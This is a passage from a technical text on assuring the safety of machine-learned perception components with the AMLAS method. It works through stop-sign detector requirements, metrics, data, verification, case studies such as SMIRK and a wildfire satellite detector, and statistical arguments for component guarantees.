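SR1 permits the detector's misses to be independent or to occur together. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all five frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is less than 1/600 of the limit of one sign in 5,000. If whatever hides the sign in one frame hides it in all of them, the chance can be as high as 5%, which is 250 times the limit.

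A car that misses the sign in those five frames won't necessarily run it. If it first detects the sign at 50 metres, it can still stop by braking at 5 m/s², provided the road has enough grip. The danger is a long run of misses, and SR1 doesn't limit how long a run can be or where in the approach the misses fall. A sign looks smallest at 80 metres, so a detector might miss every sign for the first five frames and then detect it in all the rest. At this speed the approach lasts at least 120 frames, so the detector would miss about 4% of them and satisfy SR1, but the car would always have to brake harder than planned.

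The calculation also shows that SR1 assumes, without stating it, that the vehicle travels no faster than about 74 kilometres per hour. Above that speed, the stopping distance exceeds 80 metres, so even a perfect detector that met SR1 would report the sign too late for gentle braking. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to record such assumptions in the description of the surroundings or as additional safety requirements.

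SR2 is less strict than it looks, because at 30 frames per second a false detection rate of 1% produces about 18 false stop signs a minute before any later filtering. Suppose the decision software acts only when three of the last five frames contain a detection. If errors are independent between frames, this rule cuts false alarms to about one an hour at most. But it also raises the chance of failing to confirm a real sign within the five frames to about 1 in 860, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 5,000. The rule would do little against an advertising board that looks like a stop sign, because the board stays in view for many frames.

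A safer procedure is to fix the permitted failure rate and the confirmation rule first, then work out the rate per frame. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 contain a detection, so 7 misses cause a failure. With a miss probability of *p* per image, the probability of failure is

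*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

*P* reaches the limit at *p* ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which *P* is about 5 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the images are independent and all have the same miss probability. If the component always missed in either all 12 images or none, the system would fail in 10% of cases, 500 times the permitted rate. A safety case that used this calculation would therefore need evidence for independence as well as for the miss rate.

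Borg and colleagues limit clusters of misses directly. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This is demanding, because a detector that missed pedestrians independently in 7% of images would miss more than once in about 4% of sequences, and the requirement allows only 1%. A similar requirement for stop signs could set the limit on runs of misses that the detector's interface needs.

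### Stage 2: from safety requirements to metrics

In stage 2, engineers translate the allocated requirements into properties that developers can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers work from. For example, a test program needs a definition of a correctly located sign, even though a human driver doesn't.

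AMLAS requires at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. Performance requirements set limits on measures such as accuracy. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for example because of fog or a failing sensor. Both must relate to outputs that matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, although the two mistakes count equally in a plain tally of errors.

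For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write one requirement of each kind. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 requires MLR1 to hold across a list of weather, light and damage conditions.

Mean average precision, or mAP, builds on several simpler measures. A tester first has to decide whether a predicted box matches the true box around a sign. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

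IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area that the boxes cover.

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes have an IoU of 0. The tester picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts a box above it as correct. MLR1 does not specify this threshold, although the score depends on it. The tester then calculates

precision = correct detections / all detections,

recall = correct detections / all true signs.

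The detector also gives each detection a confidence score, and developers choose how high the score must be before the vehicle uses the detection. Lowering this confidence threshold finds more signs but usually admits more false ones. Average precision covers every threshold at once. It is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*.

The "mean" in mAP is an average over object classes, so it can hide a weak class. If nine kinds of sign score 0.95 and stop signs score 0.45, the mean is still 0.90. MLR1 avoids this problem because it covers only stop signs.

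Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines recall, precision and location, which correspond to SR1, SR2 and SR3. However, a combined score lets strength in one property offset weakness in another. They warn, as do Hawkins and colleagues, that a single measure is rarely enough, and simple examples show that the warning applies to MLR1.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs with no false detections and misses the other 10% at every confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond, so its average precision is 0.90, which satisfies MLR1. But missing 10% of signs violates SR1, which allows only 5%. Raising MLR1's minimum to 0.95 would only partly solve this. Since precision can't exceed 1, an average precision of 0.95 guarantees a recall of at least 95% at some confidence threshold, but the vehicle may use a different one.

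A detector can similarly meet MLR1 but make too many false detections. For example, in 1,000 test frames with one sign each, it might find 950 signs and make one false detection in each of 50 frames, so its precision and recall are both 95%. If its precision is no lower at stricter thresholds, its average precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90. It meets MLR1 and SR1, but its false detection rate is 5% per frame, five times the limit in SR2.

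IoU is also a poor substitute for distance in metres. If the vehicle estimates distance from the apparent size of a sign, a box that is 10% too wide and too tall makes a sign 80 metres away appear about 73 metres away. This error is six times what SR3 allows, yet the IoU is still 0.83. Conversely, a box centred one metre to the left of a sign 0.75 metres wide doesn't touch the sign, so its IoU is 0, but its position satisfies SR3.

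MLR2 requires the same score in difficult conditions. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain and fog, four settings for glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. MLR2 does not specify whether the score must reach 0.90 in every combination or only overall. If 5% of test images show thick fog, a detector that fails on all of them and is perfect on the rest scores 0.95, so it would pass if only the overall score counts.

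The list omits dirt on the lens and camera failure, although Hawkins and colleagues say robustness requirements should cover sensor failure. The omission may be acceptable in a modular case, because the camera's module guarantees limits on brightness, noise and resolution. The engineers then have to check that those limits exclude these faults.

### What validation must show

Validation in stage 2 concerns the requirements, not the model. It must show that any model that satisfies MLR1 and MLR2 will also satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3 in this vehicle. The detector with 90% recall is a counterexample that refutes this claim.

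The threshold of 0.90 supports a safety argument only if every box that violates SR3 also counts as an error in the ML test. To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose showing the converse, that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3, using distances calculated from the development images. This would show only that the ML requirement is no stricter than necessary.

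Hawkins and colleagues name expert review and simulation as the two usual ways to validate requirements. For SMIRK, reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately, then went through the whole document together. The review led to two new robustness requirements, that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues also calculated braking distances at different speeds to check the rule that the detector must work once a collision is less than four seconds away. Reviews are good at finding missing requirements, but they may not catch a flawed metric. Borg and colleagues found that evaluating object detectors was unintuitive enough to warrant internal training.

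Engineers simulate a system that meets the ML requirements and observe how the car behaves. The most useful test would replace the detector with a program that makes the worst errors the requirements permit. For instance, the program could concentrate all its misses in one foggy approach to a stop sign. If the simulated car then runs the sign, the requirements need to change, even if the current model performs well.

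The stop-sign requirements would be easier to defend if they followed SR1 to SR3 more closely:

- Recall is at least 95% for signs within 80 metres, at the confidence threshold that the vehicle uses.
- False detections occur in fewer than 1% of frames, including frames without any sign.
- Position errors, in metres, stay within 1.2.
- Separate limits apply to consecutive misses and to repeated false detections of the same object.
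- Every limit holds in each listed condition, not just on average.

Existing work suggests that developers can test against requirements of this kind. Pai's requirements use recall and the rate of missed signs. Borg and colleagues limit position errors to 50 centimetres and count false positives per image. They avoid the more familiar false positive rate because it requires counting the places where the detector correctly reports nothing, and an image has no definite number of those. Developers could still use mAP to compare candidate models. Paterson and colleagues consider the choice of precise metrics for ML safety requirements an open question.

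The argument pattern for stage 2 separates the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements from the claim that the model satisfies them. Validation results support the first claim, and evidence from the later stages supports the second. The detector's module separates requirements from test results in the same way, so the argument for the requirements still holds after retraining as long as the vehicle and its ODD stay the same. The pattern also calls for a written justification of how the allocated requirements were translated into ML safety requirements. This should identify any allocated requirement that the model alone can't satisfy, such as a time limit that depends on the vehicle's computer, so that the system's engineers can deal with it.

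### Settling requirements when experts disagree

Everyone agrees on what a vehicle should do at a stop sign, but requirements are harder to set when experts disagree on the right action. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Doctors have no consensus on the right doses, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits without risk to patients. The program used reinforcement learning to learn from records of past treatment which decisions lead to the highest total reward, with survival at 90 days as the original goal.

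According to Paterson and colleagues, clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work together to define unsafe treatment and trace how the program's output could contribute to it. Expert clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds, using only measurements in the hospital records. The definitions described four hazardous scenarios, which covered too little or too much of each treatment. In one, a patient with low blood pressure receives no vasopressors and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour. "Low blood pressure" has no agreed threshold, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the program and human clinicians over a range of thresholds.

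Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty for every decision that matched a scenario. Human clinicians had made such decisions at 2.2% of the data points, and the retrained program recommended them at 1.9%. They measured this on the training records, using the same definitions as in the penalty. The result shows that a program can be trained to meet such requirements, but it can't show that patients would do better.

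The clinicians' own decisions give reason to doubt the definitions, since they made the supposedly unsafe choice at 54% of the data points with low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the records probably include some patients near the end of life. If so, the requirement classifies some reasonable decisions as hazards. The four scenarios also leave out dangers that are harder to define, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

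## Arguing from data, training and tests

Once engineers have justified the requirements, they have to show that a particular model meets them. In AMLAS, they argue this from the data (stage 3), from how developers trained and chose the model (stage 4), and from independent checks of the finished model (stage 5). The table lists the main documents engineers attach to the argument patterns for these stages, with an example of a weakness a reviewer might find in each document.

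| Document | Claim it supports | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements justification report (stage 3) | Data that meet the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets the ML safety requirements | Nobody can explain why equal numbers of each sign make the vehicle safer |
| Data validation results (stage 3) | The images meet the data requirements | Counts for heavy rain and for darkness, but none for heavy rain in darkness |
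| Development log (stage 4) | The type of model, its parameters and the training process suit the safety requirements | "Best score" is the only reason for every decision |
| Internal test results (stage 4) | The chosen model meets the requirements on the internal test data | Frames from the same video appear in the training and test data |
| Verification data justification (stage 5) | The verification data are sufficient to check the requirement in the ODD | Nearly all the images show clear days |
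| Test results (stage 5) | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers never saw | An average score hides failures in fog |
| Formal verification results (stage 5) | The model has certain properties that engineers stated mathematically | The proof concerns a simpler network than the one in the car |

### Stage 3: the data

Engineers divide their images into three sets. Developers train models and adjust settings on the development data, then use the internal test data to compare models that may be good enough to release. A separate team keeps the verification data until the developers have a finished model. Paterson and colleagues judge data by four criteria:

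- **Relevance:** the data match the system and the surroundings in which it will work.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement.
- **Accuracy:** errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within stated limits.
- **Balance:** each class has enough examples.

Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues give an example of each in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS. A complete data set for a program that reads hospital scans includes images from all four models of MRI scanner used in UK hospitals. If a car has failed to recognise people pushing bicycles, a balanced data set for it includes enough images of them.

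For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements and describe what a check of the images might find.

| Requirement | Criterion | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | The images come from a different camera | Show that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
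| DR2: every road sign in the images is one found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany | Find and remove images with irrelevant signs |
| DR3: every box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | People draw most boxes by hand and make mistakes | Train the labellers and check random samples |
| DR4: each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Balance | Too few wildlife warnings and too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife signs into one class and use fewer speed limit images |
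| DR5: samples cover each viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Too few images with heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

A reviewer could accept all five responses and still find problems. Germans drive on the right, so most signs in these images are on the right of the road, while most British signs are on the left. After the team removes the foreign signs, the images satisfy DR2 but could still train a detector to expect stop signs on the wrong side. Mirroring the images wouldn't help, because it would reverse the word "STOP". DR1 has a similar weakness, since two cameras with the same resolution can differ in colour and noise. A more direct check would be to film the same junctions with both cameras and compare the detector's results.

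DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a box around the entire frame would comply. Borg and colleagues set a limit for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian braking system. A box can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

Random samples can easily miss rare labelling errors. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, describe a more targeted check that uses confident learning to flag labels that are probably wrong, which people then review. Their tool, pyAC, works inside the Python notebooks that data scientists already use. It stores the result with the claim it supports and the versions of the data and model, so an assessor can rerun the check instead of relying on a summary. They illustrate the tool on traffic sign images but don't measure how many wrong labels remain.

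DR4 has little to do with the stop-sign hazards. SR2 limits false alarms, which trees and advertising boards could cause, but DR4 doesn't require images of either. DR5 is more relevant to the hazards but hard to check, because the listed conditions combine in so many ways. There may seem to be enough heavy-rain images even if none shows a damaged sign at dusk. If the same program generates synthetic rain for both the training and the verification images, good results may only show that the detector works in that program's rain.

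Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to justify the four criteria on safety grounds. SR1 to SR3 do not imply, for example, that every sign needs the same number of images. Experiments could provide some of the justification. Developers could remove half of the heavy-rain images, retrain the detector and measure how many more signs it misses in heavy rain. A large increase would suggest that the detector still depends heavily on the number of such images and that the developers should collect more.

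### Stage 4: training and choosing a model

Picardi and colleagues describe ML development as largely experimental, with developers changing settings by hand until a model meets the acceptance criteria. They find this unacceptable for safety-related systems and call for a log in which developers record what they changed in each attempt, which problem prompted the change and why they chose that solution. For example, if a model has memorised its training images, an entry might explain why the developers added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

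For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, because others have used it successfully in self-driving vehicles. To save computation, they start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, arguing that the road scenes are similar. A reviewer could ask for evidence of this, since a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's. Developers may also combine training techniques that have each worked well alone, but they then need to show that the combination works. They may make some decisions for other reasons, such as cost, and should explain in the log why those decisions don't compromise the safety requirements.

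Developers produce many candidate models, and several may meet the requirements. Suppose three of them give these results on the internal test data:

| Model | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.9% |
| B | 4% | 0.3% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.5% |

All three candidates meet the limits on misses and false alarms in SR1 and SR2. Developers can discard C because B is better in both respects. A and B are "Pareto optimal", meaning no other candidate improves on them in one respect without being worse in the other. The choice between them depends on the rest of the vehicle. A is probably safer if the decision software ignores isolated false detections, because it misses fewer signs. But if the car brakes after a single detection, A's false alarms could cause more rear-end collisions than its extra detections prevent.

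Developers can also make this choice without discussing it. Training software may rank models by a fitness function, which combines several measures into one score. Borg and colleagues warn that this function encodes essential trade-offs and that the project team must therefore agree on it.

Internal test results tend to overstate how well the chosen model performs. When developers compare fifty models on the same images, part of the winner's lead may be luck with those images. Results are also too good if nearly identical frames appear in both the training data and the data that developers use to judge the model. Borg and colleagues avoided this by keeping all frames from a video sequence together when they divided SMIRK's development data.

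### Stage 5: checking the finished model

Verification data must be independent because developers who see the images can fit the model to them, even unintentionally. Picardi and colleagues therefore assign a separate assurance team to assemble the data and withhold them until the developers have a final model. This protection weakens whenever a model fails verification. For example, if the assurance team reports that the detector misses signs in fog and the developers add foggy images to the training data, the old verification data have influenced the new model. A team that retrains its detector every few months will therefore need a regular supply of new verification images.

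Paterson and colleagues also want the data to be difficult. The verification team should look for realistic images at the extremes of each condition, and for combinations of conditions that have troubled human drivers or earlier self-driving systems. The data don't have to be balanced or complete, because their purpose is to expose failures, and another thousand images of clear days would probably expose few.

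Tests on difficult data can't directly show how often the detector will fail on the road. Suppose it misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in thick fog. If half of the verification images show thick fog and the rest clear weather, the detector misses 10.5% of the signs in the test. If the vehicle meets thick fog at only 2% of signs, the detector misses about 1.4% of them on the road. Jöckel and colleagues want test data to be unseen, correctly labelled and representative of the intended use, so that the results can serve as statistical estimates. A team that wants both difficult tests and an estimate of the failure rate on the road needs either two sets of images or separate results for each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs.

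Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. They propose tests to find the level of fog at which the detector no longer meets its ML safety requirements. The comparison also needs results from human drivers in similar fog.

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every small variation of an image, including variations that nobody tested. Let *h*(*x*) be the label that a classifier gives to image *x*. The classifier is locally robust at *x* if

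*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ measures how far the pixels of the two images differ and *ε* is the largest difference that the proof covers. Local robustness doesn't imply correctness. A classifier that labels everything "tree" is perfectly robust, so engineers also have to check that the original labels are right.

A limit on pixel differences does not correspond to any obvious condition on the road. Paterson and colleagues therefore propose a tool called DeepCert, in which *ε* measures a physical condition such as fog. A simple model of fog might blend each pixel with grey, where *ε* is the proportion of grey. DeepCert can then establish that no fog below a certain *ε* changes the label of any image in the verification data. In an invented example, the detector stops meeting the performance requirement when *ε* exceeds 0.5. If fog in normal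 operation stays below this level, engineers can argue that the detector is sufficiently robust to fog.

Someone still has to convert *ε* = 0.5 into metres of visibility. A uniform blend doesn't reproduce the way real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. The proof also covers only variations of the images in the verification data, so the system could still fail at an unusual junction that those images don't show. Proofs about labels don't establish that boxes are in the right place, and Paterson and colleagues suggest a separate method for this, which deals with small variations in the image.

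The verification methods also need a lot of computation, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can't yet handle networks as large as many used in industry. If engineers verify a simplified network instead, the AMLAS pattern requires them to argue that it represents the real one well enough.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an anomaly filter checks whether the image resembles the training data. The filter is a second network, trained to reproduce familiar images, and SMIRK treats an image as unfamiliar if the reproduction is poor. The filter is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

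Borg and colleagues generated all the images in the simulator. Each of eight human figures walked or ran across or along the road in 616 scenarios, and each of five simple shapes crossed it in 20. Every figure and shape appeared in only one of the three data sets.

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man; business casual woman; business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman; business casual man | Sphere; cone |
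| Verification | Business woman; child; male construction worker | Cube; pyramid |

This is a stricter separation than a random split because the network can't succeed by recognising a figure from its training. The engineers who led verification took no part in building the model and worked for a different company from those who led development. However, separating the figures makes the development data less complete. The images as a whole include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, as the data requirements specify, but the development data contain no children or construction workers.

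The full data set is 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women. Borg and colleagues based these proportions on fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. Their idea of balance therefore differs from the one in DR4, which is equal numbers.

The verification data contained 208,884 images. The table compares the network alone with the network and filter together.

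| Measure | Limit in the requirement | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the network and filter together meet every requirement. But in the last row they compare the result with a limit of 3%, while their written requirement allows only 1%, so SMIRK fails that requirement. A reviewer could find this mismatch by comparing two documents, without knowing anything about neural networks.

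The filter reduces false alarms but also rejects real people. It raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses occur within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to brake. Of these, 2,546 involve the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. Most misses of the child occur beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply, although Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group.

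The filter may reject the construction worker because nobody like him appears in the development data, although it accepts the woman, whose figure is also new. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly in later frames, so wrongly rejecting a person once could prevent the car from braking for them.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios that included every pair of values at least once. Four featured the construction worker. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK didn't brake for any of the simple shapes.

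Borg and colleagues stress that simulated data are particularly weak as negative examples, which are used to train and test the system on what it should ignore. Cubes and pyramids are poor substitutes for the animals and debris on a country road. They also count a detection as false when it finds a real pedestrian but the bounding box fits badly. Braking would be right in those cases, so the count doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

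### A wildfire detector that fails over cities

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a network that would run on eight small satellites. The network marks burning areas in an image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The network must find 95% of fires, locate them to within 6 pixels (180 metres) and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. It must do this over forests, farmland, grassland, industrial areas and cities.

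The development data came from an existing collection of satellite images of South America in 2018. A set of rules had labelled the fires automatically, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues knew that the rules might mistake intense heat in cities for fire. They compared a subset of the labels with the images by eye, found a small number of errors and considered this acceptable for a large data set.

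The developers' reasons for their main decisions show what a development log contains. They first trained the network on tiles of 128 × 128 pixels, but it missed significant areas of fire. They then reduced the tiles to 48 × 48 pixels so that the training data would include fires cut off at the edge of an image, as happens in operation. They chose the optimiser, the learning rate and the loss function because these gave the best performance. The published reasons don't explain how these choices affected the balance between missed fires and false alarms.

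On 1,000 internal test tiles, the network missed 8 fires and raised no false alarms. These figures depend on how the developers defined an error. They counted a false alarm only if the intersection over union for the area without fire fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so in a tile without any fire the network could mark 23 pixels as burning, about two hectares at 30 metres per pixel, and still score just above 0.99.

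A team from another organisation collected the verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairies. It varied the size of the fires and the amount of cloud, included images without fires, and didn't tell the developers which these were. The network failed on every urban image, making many false detections in each. It failed on only one other image, where it put a fire in the wrong place, and Hawkins and colleagues could not explain why.

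The automatic labels may have caused the urban failures. If some training labels marked hot city surfaces as fires, the network could have learned to detect those surfaces as fires. Internal tests using the same kind of labels would have counted these detections as correct. The independent team avoided this problem by choosing images from other places and checking a separate database of active fires.

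Hawkins and colleagues respond by requiring the safety case to document that the network is unsuitable for urban areas. The claim becomes more accurate but narrower than the original requirement. In a modular case, the network's module can no longer guarantee detection throughout the intended area, so the system's argument must either include another way to detect fires in cities or exclude cities.

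The network then ran on test hardware with simulated passes over Oregon, as part of AMLAS's final stage. The team judged the results by eye, because existing fire records came from satellites that had passed at different times. They counted errors in three ways:

| Way of counting | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Even the strictest count of missed fires is well within the limit of 5%. The strictest count of false alarms is 96, which is 85% more than the 52 allowed in a month, though Hawkins and colleagues report that it "marginally missed" the requirement. They describe the detections as coming from a satellite pass, which takes minutes. The limit is also lenient, because NASA's existing service averages 52 false alarms a month across the whole United States.

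### Where AMLAS applies

SMIRK and the wildfire network show that engineers can complete AMLAS and that independent tests can expose faults that developers miss. Neither system had operated in the real world when its team published the case, so the cases don't show whether AMLAS prevents accidents. Borg and colleagues worked independently of the method's creators, whereas Hawkins and Picardi helped develop it. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues reported that they were evaluating AMLAS in further case studies to learn how feasible it is and whether it produces clear safety cases.

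AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that finishes before release, and stage 5 depends on this. If a detector kept learning on the road, its verification results would describe an earlier model. Other kinds of learning also require changes to stage 3. Reinforcement learning may involve no labelled examples, so engineers would need to redefine accuracy and balance.

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS needs further work before it can cover reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and newer techniques that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They also concentrate on conventional ML components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. A stop-sign detector has a fixed set of labels, and a tester can usually tell whether its answer is right. Developers of a language model, which can give many acceptable answers to the same question, would have to define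 what counts as an error before they could argue from test results in the same way.

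## Stating the component's guarantee in numbers

The argument for the decision software depends on the detector reporting stop signs at some minimum rate. A test report gives the detector's hits and misses on one set of images, but the argument requires a rate that holds for signs the car has not yet encountered. Engineers who derive such a rate from the test counts must also state the conditions under which it holds. The result is a component contract, which guarantees certain behaviour provided that stated assumptions about the component's inputs and surroundings are true.

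Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and ask for rigorous development instead. For a trained model, he defines the probability as

*P*(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) *P*(*x*),

summed over all possible inputs *x*. Here *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets *x* right, and *P*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use. A detector that struggles with fog has a higher failure probability in a foggy valley than on a sunny plain, although its parameters are identical in both places. A guarantee in numbers therefore depends on an operational profile, which describes how often each condition or kind of input occurs in real use.

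### How many tests a guarantee needs

Suppose a detector passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true success rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A run of 59 successes therefore supports the claim that the success rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the test procedure, in which a detector with a true success rate of 95% or less would pass all 59 tests at most one time in twenty.

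Fifty-nine tests is the smallest sample that can support the claim, and the detector can't miss in any of them. If the testers allow one miss, they need 93 tests. A detector has to be much better than 95% to pass reliably, since one with a true detection rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of completing 59 tests without a miss.

The number of tests grows quickly when a requirement has to hold in every condition. The robustness requirement that Paterson and colleagues set for the stop-sign detector covers 1,728 combinations of conditions. At 59 tests each, the team needs about 102,000 independent samples, or somewhat fewer after removing combinations that can't occur, such as sun glare in darkness. Each of the 1,728 claims would still have a 5% risk of a false pass. To be 95% confident in all of them, the team could divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the sample to 204 per combination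 and about 353,000 in total.

Strict limits also take a lot of testing to verify. Showing that the component meets the illustrative limit of one missed sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, or 30,000 miles of driving at 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles.

Pai calculates a sample size for his taxiway sign detector in a different way. He wants to know the true miss rate per image to within *ε* = 0.012, half the gap between his requirement of 0.1 and the system's limit of 0.124, with at most a *δ* = 0.001 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is, gives

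*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / 2*ε*² ≈ 26,393 images.

An approximation that uses the expected miss rate of 0.1 needs only about 6,800. Both figures assume independent images.

### Why video frames are not independent

Misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light, often behind the same obstacle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests at 10 and 25 miles per hour in which a person partly hid a stop sign. Detection confidence fell sharply within the critical range even though the car was getting closer.

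A standard correction estimates how many independent samples a set of frames is worth. If *n* frames come from approaches of *k* frames each, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same approach, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

A team could collect 102,000 frames from 850 approaches of 120 frames each. With *ρ* = 0.5, those frames provide as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, which is less than one for each of the 1,728 combinations.

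The simplest remedy is to count approaches instead of frames. An approach succeeds if the detector reports the sign early and steadily enough for the car to stop. This count also gives the decision software's developers the figure they need, without a calculation that treats misses as independent. However, 59 approaches to the same junction on the same afternoon still share the sign, the weather and the background, so the sample has to include different signs on different days.

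### Allowing for wrong labels and use outside the ODD

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works out a guarantee for a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A failure occurs when an image contains a stop sign but the component reports none and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The probability of failure must be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, a component exactly at the limit would fail about 200 times. To show with 99.99% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the testers must find fewer than 149 failures.

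This calculation assumes perfect labels and a car that never leaves the ODD. Kläs and colleagues replace these assumptions with estimates and give credit for safeguards that work while the car is driving. The last column of the table shows the upper bound that the tests must establish on the failure rate. Each row adds its allowance to those in the rows above.

| Allowance | Assumed figure | Bound the tests must establish |
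|---|---|---|
| None | Target of 0.002 | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the ODD | 0.05% of uses, all of which fail | 0.0015 |
| Warnings about doubtful results | 30% of failures trigger a warning | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning shows that the car has left Germany | Detects 49.5% of uses outside the ODD | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | 0.1% of labels, each hiding a failure | 0.0015 |

The 30% figure is deliberately cautious. In the example, the warning system catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but a sample of that size supports only 30% at the required confidence. Wrong labels have a large effect because the target is small. Without the other allowances, the number of observed failures must be below 149, and a labelling error rate of 0.1% lowers that limit to 64.

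No test can measure how often cars will leave the ODD in future, so Kläs and colleagues combine fleet data with expert estimates, and the final 99.99% is only as reliable as those estimates. They name correlation between images as a threat but don't include it in the calculation. If the 100,000 images came from 1,000 approaches, and all the images from an approach succeeded or failed together, even a test with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.9%, more than four times the target.

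### CUBICS: a guarantee for each situation

A single failure rate also hides differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a contract with a separate guarantee for each situation. Evidence for each guarantee can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component processes real sensor data on the road but the vehicle ignores its output. Each object that the component should have detected counts as a success or a failure.

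Engineers first choose context dimensions, such as weather and time of day, and divide each into a few values. A situation is one combination of these values, such as fog at dawn or dusk. The contract's assumptions describe how likely each situation is, and its guarantees describe how well the component works in each. In a rely-guarantee module interface, the guarantee may not hold if an assumption is false. In CUBICS, a change in the weather instead shifts weight from one guarantee to another.

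For the stop-sign detector, such a contract might guarantee that it reports the sign in time on at least 95% of approaches in light fog and at least 70% in thick fog. The developers of the decision software could then specify a lower speed in thick fog, which they couldn't do if they had only an average.

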